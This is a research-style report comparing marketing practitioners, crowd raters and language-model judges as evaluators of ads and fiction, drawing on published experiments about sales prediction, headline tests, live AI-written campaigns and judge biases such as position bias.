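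Written criteria reveal a panel's taste but don't make it neutral. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their experts came from "highbrow" literary fiction, and that the tests could undervalue a story told from a single viewpoint or one that works inventively within a strict traditional form. Tests for advertising would need different questions, perhaps including whether the idea could support a second ad, and they would also reflect the preferences of the people who wrote them.

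### Picking the ad that sold

Experts can agree with one another and still be wrong about what an ad will achieve. In *Marketers' intuitions about the sales effectiveness of advertisements* (2016), Hartnett, Kennedy and colleagues at the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, an Australian centre for marketing research, showed marketers around the world pairs of television ads. One ad in each pair had generated sales and the other had not. The marketers picked the ad that had generated sales no more often than chance would predict.

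Romaniuk, in *If AI took over making marketing decisions, would anyone notice?*, reports that more than 600 marketers made 1,909 choices, of which 52 per cent were correct. Tossing a coin for each choice would usually have produced a score between 48 and 52 per cent. Hartnett and Kennedy (2017), in *How's Your Judgement?*, a talk on what appears to be the same research, reported that 51 per cent of about 2,200 predictions were correct. Their roughly 700 participants worked for one global consumer-goods company and its agencies, and included creative staff as well as marketers.

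Staff in consumer insights, who study customers, did a little better and were right 61 per cent of the time, according to Romaniuk. Experience with the product category also helped, but years in marketing and responsibility for approving ads made no difference.

The study leaves open the possibility that practitioners' judgment is useful when ideas are still rough. The ads had presumably all passed the company's own approval process before they aired. Marketers may be good at rejecting hopeless scripts and still be unable to rank the ones that remain.

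Errors in the sales data could also hide some skill, because ordinary swings in sales can swamp the effect of one ad, but they are unlikely to hide much. If the sales data were wrong about the winner in one pair out of five, a measured accuracy of 52 per cent would correspond to a true accuracy of about 53 per cent.

Romaniuk's explanation is that marketers learn very little from their work. They make some decisions so often and so quickly that they never check the results. Other decisions are so rare and so specific to their circumstances that the lessons don't accumulate. Hartnett and Kennedy recommend using structured checklists, combining several people's independent predictions, and writing predictions down so they can be checked against results.

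Combining predictions helps only if the individuals have some skill. If nine people each had a 52 per cent chance of being right about any pair, and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right about 55 per cent of the time. With the insights staff's accuracy of 61 per cent, the majority would be right about 75 per cent of the time. A real panel would gain less, because colleagues tend to share some of their mistakes.

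A model judge that perfectly reproduced these marketers' choices would also be only 52 per cent accurate at picking the ad that sold.

### Can models forecast the winner?

Companies can also train a model on results without using practitioners. Much of the public evidence on this comes from Upworthy, an American website that ran A/B tests on many of its articles between 2013 and 2015, showing visitors one of several headlines at random and counting the clicks. In one test, a headline that presented Yoko Ono as New York's last defence against fracking drew 34 clicks from 2,734 showings, while one about the state's last chance to save its water supply drew 15 from 2,675.

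Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, asked language models to pick the winner from pairs of Upworthy headlines. How they used the models mattered enormously:

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted | about 50% |
| GPT-4, prompted without examples | 57% |
| GPT-4, prompted with examples | 60–65% |
| Simple statistical model trained on numerical representations of the headlines | 82.5% |
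| Llama-3 (8 billion parameters), fine-tuned on past results | 83.4% |

Llama-3 was much smaller than GPT-4, but it had the advantage of being trained on thousands of Upworthy's own winning and losing headlines, whereas GPT-4 had only its general training. All of these models are old, and a current model might do better from a prompt alone.

The models' 83 per cent and the marketers' 52 per cent are not comparable, so they are not evidence that models beat people. The marketers' choices between television ads were checked against sales, while the models' choices between headlines were checked against clicks. Ye and colleagues also kept only the pairs whose click rates differed significantly, 39,158 out of 140,655. The other 72 per cent had no clear winner, even after thousands of visitors.

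Forecasts may be more useful as a starting point for a live test than as a replacement for one. Ye and colleagues' system treats a forecast as a small amount of earlier evidence. For example, a predicted click rate of 1 per cent might count as 1,000 showings with 10 clicks. The system then shows the headlines to real visitors and sends more of them to the headlines that do well. As actual clicks accumulate, they gradually outweigh the forecast. In simulations on the Upworthy data, the system collected 8 to 9 per cent more clicks than a standard A/B test when there were few visitors, and 4 to 5 per cent more when there were many.

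Predicting the size of an effect is harder than picking a winner. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, who work at Spotify, used the same archive in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), after removing tests affected by a fault in how Upworthy assigned visitors. Across 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not, the question headlines drew fewer clicks. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, predict each headline's click rate ten times and averaged its answers.

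| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question on click rate (percentage points) | Share of the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 | 100% |
| Model's raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| After linear correction | −0.056 | 48% |
| After correction with gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| After correction with a random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The shares other than 39 per cent are calculated from the estimates. The model predicted the direction of the effect correctly but underestimated its size by more than half. The corrections use past tests to learn how the model's predictions translate into real click rates. Persson and colleagues conclude that the two more flexible methods, the trees and the random forest, close the gap, because the remaining difference is small enough to be chance. But these methods' estimates still fall about a third short, so a safer conclusion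 is that 417 tests can't settle whether a gap remains.

A correction of this kind assumes that the model's prediction captures everything about a change that matters to real readers, and that the relationship between predictions and behaviour is the same in the new test as in the old ones. Past data can show that an assumption has failed, but they can't guarantee that it will hold for something nobody has tried. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a plain-language account of the research, adds that a correction can go out of date when the provider changes the model. It recommends using predictions to reject weak ideas before a test, but still running the test.

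This is a serious restriction for creative work, because a forecast based on precedents is least trustworthy when an idea has no close precedent. Headlines phrased as questions have a long record of results, but Idea B, if it is as original as it looks, has none.

### AI copy in live campaigns

Field tests publish the copy and measure how people respond, so they don't rely on forecasts. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest, which compared machine-written product titles with the existing human ones in display ads for a million products on Alibaba's shopping platform. Titles from a small model given only a simple prompt drew 9.83 per cent fewer clicks than the human titles. After the researchers trained the same kind of model on titles that had beaten human ones in earlier live tests, its titles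 drew 4.76 per cent more clicks than the human titles.

The training gave more weight to large wins and to wins repeated in a second, identical test, because many products get so few views that the apparent winner is a fluke. Clicks rose by 1.11 per cent when the platform used the system for all its traffic. The human titles were also a weak baseline. Merchants or the platform had written them, and Chen and colleagues describe them as often stuffed with keywords.

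A test at Meta comes closer to comparing professional taste with results. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a tool that suggests rewordings of an advertiser's text. One was trained to imitate curated examples, which hired writers and a larger model had written to instructions such as making the text clearer or focusing on a selling point. The other, AdLlama, was trained the same way and then trained further on which ads Facebook users had clicked. The test ran for ten weeks with nearly 35,000 advertisers, and the click rate was 6.7 per cent higher in the group given AdLlama.

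So imitating what somebody considered good ad writing got fewer clicks than was possible. The size of the difference is less certain, because the result was only moderately significant (p = 0.03). Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more variations of their ads, and since Facebook favours whichever variation performs best, part of the gain may come from having more to choose from.

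A series of trials at the online retailer Wine Access is especially useful because it measured profits, which clicks don't capture. According to Chicago Booth's *AI Is Coming for the Marketing Department*, the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu randomly assigned customers to get promotional emails written by the company's three staff writers, by an AI model, or by a model with a human editor, or to a control group that got no emails. Each trial lasted two weeks. All three kinds of email raised profits well above the control group's, generally by about the same amount. In the trial that used Claude with a simple prompt, projected annual profits on the featured wines were about $5.5 million with the AI emails and $5 million with the staff writers' emails.

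The Alibaba and Wine Access results differ on whether a prompt is enough. The tasks were very different, and so was the strength of the models. A wine email is several hundred words long and draws on tasting notes and other facts that the company supplies, so a strong general model has plenty of material to use.

Judged quality is weakly related to clicks. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) had members of the public make ads for a think tank's annual report, each working with either another person or an AI agent. Other lay people rated the text on a seven-point scale, and the researchers ran about 2,000 of the ads on X. The average ad drew 140 clicks per 100,000 showings, and each extra point for text quality was associated with about five more, an increase of about 3.5 per cent. Overall, ads from human pairs and human-AI pairs performed equally well.

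In several of these campaigns, practitioners still judged the work, although they no longer wrote it. Meta's advertisers chose which suggestions to run and could edit them. In one of the wine trials, a writer reviewed the AI emails before they went out, according to another Chicago Booth article. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes an Instagram campaign in which marketers checked the images against brand standards. The AI-made images had a click rate of 0.98 per cent, against 0.65 per cent for a professional designer's. These results are for AI work that someone had checked, so they don't show how unchecked work would have performed.

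### What clicks leave out

Many practitioners would answer that clicks and two weeks of sales are the wrong test. Jiang and colleagues concede that the click rate is a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal, and they measured only ads meant to prompt an immediate response. Brand advertising is meant to be seen and remembered. Idea B, for example, is meant to make people think of one brand when they run out of dog food next spring, and it could work even if hardly anyone clicked on it.

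*Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025) reports three experiments with a video game company and more than a million of its users. AI-revised emails raised opening rates by up to 22 per cent and click rates by up to 20 per cent, but their effects on whether customers stayed were inconsistent.

A/B tests also don't measure how original an ad is, because they compare it with another ad and not with everything else people see. Ju and Aral found that ads made by people working with an AI agent were more alike than ads made by people working with each other. If every pet-food brand adopted the wording that wins clicks today, each company's tests could show a gain without detecting that the brands had become harder to tell apart.

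But standing out may have little commercial value. An article published by The Marketing Society reports that, of the usual measures of an ad, how much people liked it was the best predictor of effectiveness and how well it stood out was the worst. This is a reason to ask the audience rather than an award jury.

The defence also depends on practitioners being able to recognise effects that clicks don't measure, and showing that clicks are an incomplete measure doesn't establish this. Hartnett and colleagues tested marketers on sales rather than clicks, using ads for television, a traditional medium for building brands, and the marketers still did no better than chance. Romaniuk's explanation is that marketers seldom see the results of their decisions, so they learn little from them. This suggests that effects that take years to appear would be even harder for them to predict, because the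 people who chose a brand campaign may have changed jobs by the time it succeeds or fails.

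## Crowd raters and how their preferences differ from practitioners'

Marketers were right only about half the time when picking which ad sold, so a client might reasonably ask members of the public instead. Lay raters are easy to recruit and probably closer to the eventual audience, but they differ from practitioners in what they prefer, not just in how consistently they judge. In two experiments on fiction, trained judges preferred human writing, while lay judges preferred text that language models had written from a prompt.

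### Imitating fifty authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Almost all the writers had taken or were taking a master's degree in creative writing at a leading American university. They wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each passage, the writer received 20 extracts from the author's books, a description of the style, and a summary of a real passage whose content the new one had to cover. The models received the same instructions. The researchers collected three human versions for each author and paired each with a machine-written version, making 150 pairs.

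For each of 30 living authors, the researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) a copy of GPT-4o on everything the author had published except the passage used in the test. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the model to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. Each of the 30 models wrote one excerpt, which was compared with each of the three human versions, making another 90 pairs.

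The 28 writers and 516 lay readers judged the pairs without being told who or what had written each excerpt. The writers never judged their own work. The lay readers, recruited through the research platform Prolific, were native-born residents of Britain or the United States with a college degree but no specialised training in writing. Three writers and about 20 lay readers judged each pair. They chose the better-written excerpt and, in a separate task that also showed the author's original passage, the excerpt closer to it in style and voice. They made 10,920 choices in total.

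### What the odds ratios mean

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If readers choose the AI excerpt 70 per cent of the time, its odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The odds ratio here is the odds of readers choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of their choosing the human one. A ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, and a higher ratio means they preferred the AI excerpt.

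Readers had to pick one excerpt or the other, so the human excerpt's odds in this example are 0.3/0.7, the inverse of the AI's. Dividing by them is the same as squaring 2.33, which gives an odds ratio of about 5.4. To get back from the odds ratio (OR) to the share of choices:

AI's share = √OR / (1 + √OR)

| Excerpts and question | Trained readers: odds ratio | AI's share | Lay readers: odds ratio | AI's share |
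|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Prompted AI, style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

(The paper gives the shares for the fine-tuned excerpts. Those for the prompted excerpts come from the formula.)

Trained readers chose the human excerpt a little under three times as often as the AI one. The odds ratio of 0.13 could be misread as meaning nearly eight times as often, and Chakrabarty and colleagues do write of "six- to eight-fold preferences".

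That is still a strong preference, and lay readers leaned the other way. The two groups were about 30 percentage points apart on the quality of prompted text. Fine-tuning cut the gap to 12 points, mostly because trained readers switched their preference. They evidently objected to something in the prompted prose that training on an author's books could remove.

The size of the reversal is less certain. GPT-4o corrected the grammar and awkward phrasing of the fine-tuned excerpts before anyone judged them, while at least one human excerpt still had a misspelling when it was judged. There were also only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, each used three times. The models date from 2024, so the result for prompted text may not hold for current models.

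### Agreement within each group

Trained readers agreed with one another far more than lay readers did. On the quality of prompted text, kappa was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among lay readers. Two trained readers would pick the same excerpt more than 70 per cent of the time, and two lay readers about 55 per cent, barely better than chance. After fine-tuning, kappa for quality rose to 0.67 among trained readers but only to 0.12 among lay readers.

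The trained readers' explanations suggest that they were reacting to the same features. One passage, in the style of Tony Tulathimutte, is about a man who comes out to everyone he knows by email and gets an anticlimactic response. All three trained readers preferred the human version to the one GPT-4o wrote from a prompt. Two of them objected to a simile comparing the following weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle, and two objected to one comparing email subject lines to tarot cards.

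Some of this agreement may come from shared training, since the trained readers had attended a handful of similar programmes.

### Writing that a detector can spot

Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be machine-written. It flagged 97 per cent of the prompted AI excerpts and 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted pairs, the odds of trained readers choosing an excerpt for quality were about 7.5 times as high at the bottom of Pangram's scale as at the top. Lay readers did not penalise detectable text.

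This adds less to the main result than it seems to. Pangram gave most human excerpts a score of about 0 and most prompted AI excerpts a score of about 1, so its score was nearly a label for who had written the text. The penalty of 7.5 is therefore close to the inverse of the original odds ratio (1/0.13, or 7.7). After fine-tuning, the penalty largely disappeared, but Pangram flagged only about one of the 30 fine-tuned excerpts, which left very little detectable text to penalise.

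Clichés were part of what the trained readers disliked. The researchers had a language model list the clichés in each excerpt, and counted only those that two of the researchers had independently confirmed. Cliché density accounted for 16 per cent of the link between detectability and the trained readers' choices, and adding two other features of style raised this to 25 per cent. These measurements therefore don't capture most of what put the trained readers off.

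### The reasons each group gave

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had the trained readers and 131 lay readers explain each choice in a few sentences, then compared the explanations. Lay readers tended to favour an excerpt because it flowed well, was better organised or was easier to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they usually called a passage moving or powerful without saying why. Trained readers wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79, and quoted the text more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, what the passage revealed about a character's inner life, and whether an image suited the scene. They also marked excerpts down for explaining too much.

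The same text could therefore attract praise from one group and complaints from the other. A trained reader preferred the fine-tuned version of the Tulathimutte passage, admiring its distinctive voice and internet slang. A lay reader had to reread that version and preferred the human one for its simple language, so a general fondness for AI text can't fully explain lay taste. Ease of reading explains both this lay reader's choice and lay readers' liking for prompted text, which is usually smooth.

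The questionnaire may have encouraged that emphasis. Its instructions to both groups listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness as things to consider when judging quality, but not originality. The lay reader who preferred the simpler Tulathimutte passage called its language "effective, fluent and coherent", nearly repeating the question. Explanations written after a choice can also be rationalisations, and trained readers have had years of practice at producing convincing ones. In an interview after the source was revealed, one of the writers admitted to looking mainly for readability.

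Chakrabarty and Dhillon also give results by majority vote. Trained readers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7 per cent of the prompted pairs and the AI excerpt in 62.2 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Lay readers preferred the AI excerpt in 68.9 per cent of the fine-tuned pairs. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, although it was in the larger analysis. With only 90 majority verdicts in each group, the smaller study could easily have missed a real difference. It also used the same 28 writers, both as authors and as judges, so it is not an independent replication.

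### Stories from three words

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) provide independent evidence in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*. They asked 60 people and 60 language models to write stories of at most five sentences containing three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", while avoiding the obvious plot. The people were Prolific users with no particular skill at writing. After discarding unsuitable entries, the researchers had 431 stories.

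Two graduate students in psychology with experience of creative writing rated all of them. The paper calls them experts, though by the usage explained earlier they are closer to quasi-experts. A separate group of 96 lay raters judged 273 of the stories, with five ratings for each. Three language models rated the full set. The average creativity ratings, on a five-point scale, were:

| Judges | Human stories | AI stories |
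|---|---|---|
| Trained students | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Lay raters | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Language models | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The two human groups had opposite preferences between the human and machine stories, each by about 1.2 points. Lay raters guessed the source correctly 81 per cent of the time, so mistaking machine stories for human ones does not fully explain their preference. The students guessed correctly 94 per cent of the time, so hiding the source did little to keep any prejudice they had from affecting their ratings.

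Ismayilzada and colleagues then looked for measurable features that predicted the ratings. The students' ratings rose most strongly with a story's distance in meaning from the other stories written for the same three words. Lay ratings fell with that distance and rose with the number of different words in the story. The researchers conclude that elaborate language can look like creativity to an untrained reader. That is plausible, but AI stories were also longer and more alike than human ones, and the researchers did not analyze the AI and human stories separately. Lay raters might have liked some other quality of the AI stories that coincided with a large vocabulary.

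Apart from their training, the students had the advantage of reading many more of the stories. They read all 431, or more than 100 for each set of words, while a lay rater read about 14 on average. The phrase "in the heart of the" occurred 33 times in the AI stories, while no five-word phrase occurred more than twice in the human ones. Someone who reads that phrase once may find it atmospheric, but anyone who reads the whole collection will get tired of it.

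The study therefore can't separate the effect of the students' background from the effect of how much they had read. A better test would have some lay raters read the whole collection before scoring it, and some trained writers score only a few stories. The distinction matters for advertising because a client can show crowd raters fifty rival campaigns in an afternoon but can't train them as copywriters.

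### One word with four meanings

Crowd raters may also disagree because they understand the question differently. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) took ten winning stories from a flash fiction competition and had GPT-4o write a new story from a short summary of each premise. They asked 60 people on Prolific which story in each pair was "kitschier". The AI stories received 50.7 per cent of the votes, about what we would expect if the raters saw no difference or weren't paying attention.

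But the researchers had also asked the participants what they meant by kitsch. The answers fell into four groups, and a second study with 101 people had each participant choose one of the four definitions before judging the stories:

| Chosen definition of kitsch | Votes calling the AI story kitschier |
|---|---|
| Sentimental or emotionally manipulative | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and instantly accessible | 70.6% |
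| Badly written or in bad taste | 31.8% |
| Quirky, with appeal to a niche taste | 42.2% |

The even split in the first study came from averaging opposite answers. People who took kitsch to mean sentimentality usually pointed to the machine's story, and people who took it to mean bad writing usually pointed to the human one. Adding more raters would have made the estimate more precise but left it at about 50 per cent.

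Participants chose their own definitions, so those who chose "bad writing" may have differed from the others in taste as well as vocabulary. The study also used only ten pairs and one model. Still, the pattern appeared in both rounds. "Creative" and "on brand" are probably not much clearer to lay raters than "kitsch". For example, one rater may call an ad creative because it is surprising, and another because it is well made.

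Overall, 67 per cent of votes for the more enjoyable story went to the AI story, and this share did not differ significantly between the four groups. People who defined kitsch as easy reading chose the AI story as more enjoyable 80 per cent of the time when they thought it the kitschier one, and 52 per cent of the time otherwise. Klinge and colleagues warn that asking people which story they like better won't measure artistic value. Asking people whether they enjoyed an ad is likewise a poor way to find out whether it is original, although enjoyment may be what the client wants to measure.

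### Carelessness, taste and missing knowledge

Low agreement among crowd raters can come from inattention, real differences in taste, or a lack of knowledge that the task requires. Each cause has a different remedy, and researchers can't tell from a kappa of 0.08 which one applies.

Random clicking pulls every result towards 50 per cent. Suppose the lay readers in the author-style experiment shared the trained readers' taste, and so would have chosen prompted AI text 27 per cent of the time, but a third of them clicked at random. The AI's share would have been about 35 per cent. More random clicking could not have raised it above 50 per cent, and Chakrabarty and colleagues observed 57 per cent. Skimming is harder to rule out, because people who read quickly will tend to choose whichever excerpt is easier to read quickly, and that produces a consistent preference for smooth prose.

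When raters differ in taste, each one is consistent but they disagree with each other, often in recognisable groups. Asking the same people to judge some pairs again after a delay would help distinguish taste from carelessness, because a rater with a definite taste should usually repeat the verdict and a careless one often won't. Where the groups are real, the useful result is each group's size and preferences, because an ad that half the audience loves and half dislikes may be a better purchase than one that everybody finds acceptable.

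Missing knowledge leads many raters to make the same errors. Chakrabarty and Dhillon quote a lay reader who complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences. If the question is which excerpt sounds like Wallace, the complaint shows that the reader didn't know or notice this essential trait of his style. But a reader judging which excerpt is better written may know all about Wallace and still dislike his writing.

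One test is to supply the missing information and see whether the verdict changes. The style question came close to this, because readers had the author's own passage beside the two imitations. Lay readers still divided almost evenly over the prompted excerpts, while trained readers strongly preferred the human ones, so an example was evidently not enough to make the relevant differences visible to lay readers. With the fine-tuned excerpts, lay readers chose the AI version 80 per cent of the time, and their agreement on style rose from a kappa of 0.10 to 0.26. Readers recruited in the same way could therefore agree somewhat better when the difference was plainer to them, which also counts against inattention as the main explanation.

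### How good is the data from crowd platforms?

The most detailed recent figures on careless raters come from a factual task. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025), 420 Prolific workers compared pairs of answers like those AI search engines write from web pages. Five workers judged each pair on seven qualities, such as coverage and how easy the answer was to follow. The researchers accepted only people who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 99 per cent.

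Even so, average agreement was only 0.19 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate each worker's competence from the pattern of votes. Removing roughly the weakest quarter raised agreement to 0.41. An approval record on the platform was evidently not enough to identify reliable workers.

This kind of filter is riskier for creative work. It has no answer key, so it rates workers as less competent when their votes don't fit the pattern of everyone else's. Removing these workers is bound to raise agreement. Those discarded over a factual question are probably careless, but those discarded over a campaign idea may include careful people with unusual taste, and the filter would make the crowd look more unanimous than the audience is. Checks that don't depend on the verdict, such as a question about what happened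 in the story, are safer.

Some pairs were also too close to judge reliably. For about a fifth of the pairs, the five workers reached no majority on most of the seven qualities. Three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs, and their agreement was barely better than chance (average alpha 0.03). Unlike the crowd workers, they often chose the neutral option. Allowing ties and encouraging raters to use them would keep some of these guesses out of the data.

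The question format also affected agreement. When workers scored single answers on a four-point scale, agreement was only 0.21 even after the competence filter, about half the figure for pairwise comparisons.

Minimum time requirements catch only the most blatant cheating. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded participants who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but two excerpts can total 900 words, which take most people more than three minutes to read. Gienapp and colleagues required an average of at least 20 seconds per answer, which they estimated was enough time for a fast reader to read half an answer.

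Raters who let a chatbot answer for them are a newer problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the written explanations through Pangram and excluded anyone who had used AI to compose them. One good reason to ask for explanations is that they make this check possible. But the check can exclude someone who read both excerpts carefully and used a chatbot only to tidy up the explanation, and it can miss someone who asked a chatbot which excerpt was better and then explained its choice in their own words.

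Gienapp and colleagues monitored the people they hired to write answers much more closely. Their software recorded the text several times a second, and the researchers replayed each session to look for pasted text, sudden jumps in length, perfectly even typing and a lack of corrected errors. They had screened the writers before hiring them and told them about the checks, but still had to have 86 answers redone because of spam or suspected use of writing tools. The final collection contains 903 answers. Because the figure covers writers, it doesn't show how many raters use AI, but it suggests that warnings and careful recruitment aren't enough to prevent it.

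Lay raters who copied a language model's scores would be hard to detect from the results alone. In the three-word story experiment, language models preferred AI stories even more strongly than lay raters did, so copied scores would have strengthened the crowd's apparent preference for them without making the totals look unusual.

### The case for asking a crowd

A crowd's average can be reliable even when individual raters often disagree. In the author-style experiment, pairs of lay readers agreed only about 55 per cent of the time, but lay readers gave 2,850 verdicts on the quality of prompted text. They preferred the AI excerpt an estimated 57 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent range of about 55 to 59 per cent. The trained readers gave 450 verdicts, and their range is wider, at 20 to 35 per cent.

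The same is true to a lesser extent for a single pair of texts. If we treat kappa as a rough measure of one reader's reliability, then by the earlier formula for averaging raters, the average of 19 lay readers has a reliability of about 0.62 and that of three trained readers about 0.68. Reaching 0.8 would take around 46 lay readers or six trained ones.

For some purposes, lay taste is the right thing to measure. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that college-educated readers are closer to the book-buying public than trained writers are. They also cite a blind quiz of more than 86,000 *New York Times* readers, 54 per cent of whom preferred the AI passages. People who choose to take a newspaper quiz aren't a random sample, but the result is close to the 57 per cent from paid readers, so the preference doesn't seem to be limited to people who are paid to answer surveys.

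The case is stronger for advertising, because many of the qualities lay readers rewarded are ones an ad needs. Long sentences may be the wrong thing to criticize in David Foster Wallace, but they are a real fault in a poster that people see for three seconds. Crowds can also report directly how much they like an ad, which was the best predictor of effectiveness in The Marketing Society's article. They are much less able to say whether a rival has already used the idea.

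Careful recruitment can make a crowd more like the intended audience. Chakrabarty and colleagues used Prolific to select readers by education and country of birth, and a pet-food brand testing ads could recruit people who buy food for their own dogs. But these raters would still be paid to read the ads, whereas a real customer might ignore them.

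## Language models as judges and the preferences they bring

Lay readers often preferred smooth machine prose that trained writers disliked. Language models can prefer it even more strongly, as they did in the experiment with stories written from three given words. Researchers and companies still use model judges widely because they are fast and cheap and can read large numbers of texts. The evidence for trusting them with creative work comes mostly from ordinary chat.

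### How a model judge works

A language model judge receives a prompt containing the text, a description of what to look for and the form the answer should take. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) called the model "an objective text evaluator" in their prompt, defined a single quality, such as surprise, and asked for a score from 1 to 5, a justification of at most 30 words and a short excerpt as evidence. They had first asked for scores on all 11 qualities at once. Those scores were too closely correlated to separate a fluent but derivative story from a rough but inventive one, so the researchers asked about each quality in a new conversation.

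For a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains both texts, labelled A and B. The model can write out its choice, or researchers can read the choice from the model's probabilities. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, ended their prompt with "The more creative response is Response" and compared the model's probabilities for A and B as the next word. Comparing probabilities works even with models that were not trained to follow instructions, and it distinguishes strong preferences from weak ones.

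The wording of the question can greatly affect a model's judgement. Nik Khah and Bahreini checked whether each of their seven judges preferred a story to the same words in random order. When the prompt asked which was "better", all seven passed. When it asked which was "more creative", the two models without further training passed and the other five failed, one of them choosing the scrambled version 87 per cent of the time. These models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and a leading model may not make this mistake. But anyone who plans to use a model judge can run the same check with little effort.

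The judge then sees each pair again in the opposite order, and researchers usually record a tie if the verdict changes. Nik Khah and Bahreini instead average the two probabilities, so a dog-food idea that gets 0.8 when shown first and 0.4 when shown second ends up with 0.6. Scoring each text in its own prompt avoids order effects, but the judge no longer compares the texts directly. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) used this method for answers from an AI dental hygiene coach.

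Finally, the researcher combines the verdicts across briefs, and often across several judges, by averaging or majority vote. As with crowd raters, combining verdicts can't remove a preference that all the judges share, such as a preference for AI prose.

### The argument from chat

The usual argument for letting language models stand in for human judges of creative work is that strong models matched human preferences on general chat in 2023, and that creative work is similar enough to chat for that result to carry over. Zheng and colleagues' figure of more than 80 per cent agreement supports the claim about chat, but the claim that creative work is similar enough is much weaker.

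A judge can often choose between two chat answers by checking for mistakes, such as a wrong fact or an ignored instruction. But two competent ideas for a dog-food campaign may contain no mistakes, in which case the choice depends only on the judge's preferences.

Agreement was already lower in fields that require professional knowledge. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of AI answers to questions from their own fields. The model judge agreed with the dietitians 68 per cent of the time and with the psychologists 64 per cent, against 50 per cent by chance. Disagreement among the experts may explain some of the shortfall.

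Results for fiction are similar. Fein and colleagues asked general-purpose models which of two stories had won more votes on Reddit or was better written. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched the readers' votes on 73 per cent of pairs, while two small open models did so on 58 and 60 per cent.

The best evidence on the other side comes from poetry. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) used 90 poems from an earlier study. Thirty came from the prestigious magazine *Poetry*, thirty from magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem, and thirty from an online forum for beginners, where they had received no positive feedback. Lay judges in the earlier study tended to rate poems from less prestigious venues higher, and their quality ratings had a rank correlation of −0.33 with the venue's standing. Claude 3 Opus reached 0.87 and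 GPT-4o 0.82 when they read the poems 15 at a time. Claude's correlation fell to 0.57 when it had to rank all 90 in one prompt.

On this task, the models came far closer to editors' taste than lay people did. But the three groups of poems differed widely in standing, which made them easier to tell apart than two good ideas would be. Unlike a new campaign idea, some of the poems may also have been in the models' training data, perhaps with the name of the magazine attached, since all of them had appeared by 2015.

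A client therefore can't use agreement on chat to determine how well a model judges advertising. That depends on the task and on how much the model responds to things unrelated to quality.

### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to favour a text because of where it appears. The favoured position varies by judge and task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries. It favoured the summary shown second in 794 of them and the one shown first in one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second summary, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) the same model usually favoured the answer shown first, on 21 of 29 questions. A correction worked out on one task may therefore increase the bias on another.

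The cause of this sensitivity to order is not settled. A language model processes a prompt in order, so it reads only the second text with the other already in view. Training seems to add to the problem, since Nik Khah and Bahreini found that their judges became more sensitive to order as training went on. *DIAL* (2026) reports that sensitivity also varies with the difficulty of the comparison. A judge that can't tell which text is better may fall back on position, much as some of Nik Khah and Bahreini's judges settled on one answer slot when given scrambled text. This is a particular worry for creative work, where many comparisons are close.

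Researchers measure position bias either by the judge's overall lean towards one position or by how often its verdict changes when the two texts swap places. On general chat, *Reliability without Validity* found a lean of 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so each position won almost exactly half the time, and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, so one position won about 69 per cent of the time. A judge with no overall lean can still change many verdicts if it favours the first text in half of the close pairs and the second text in the rest.

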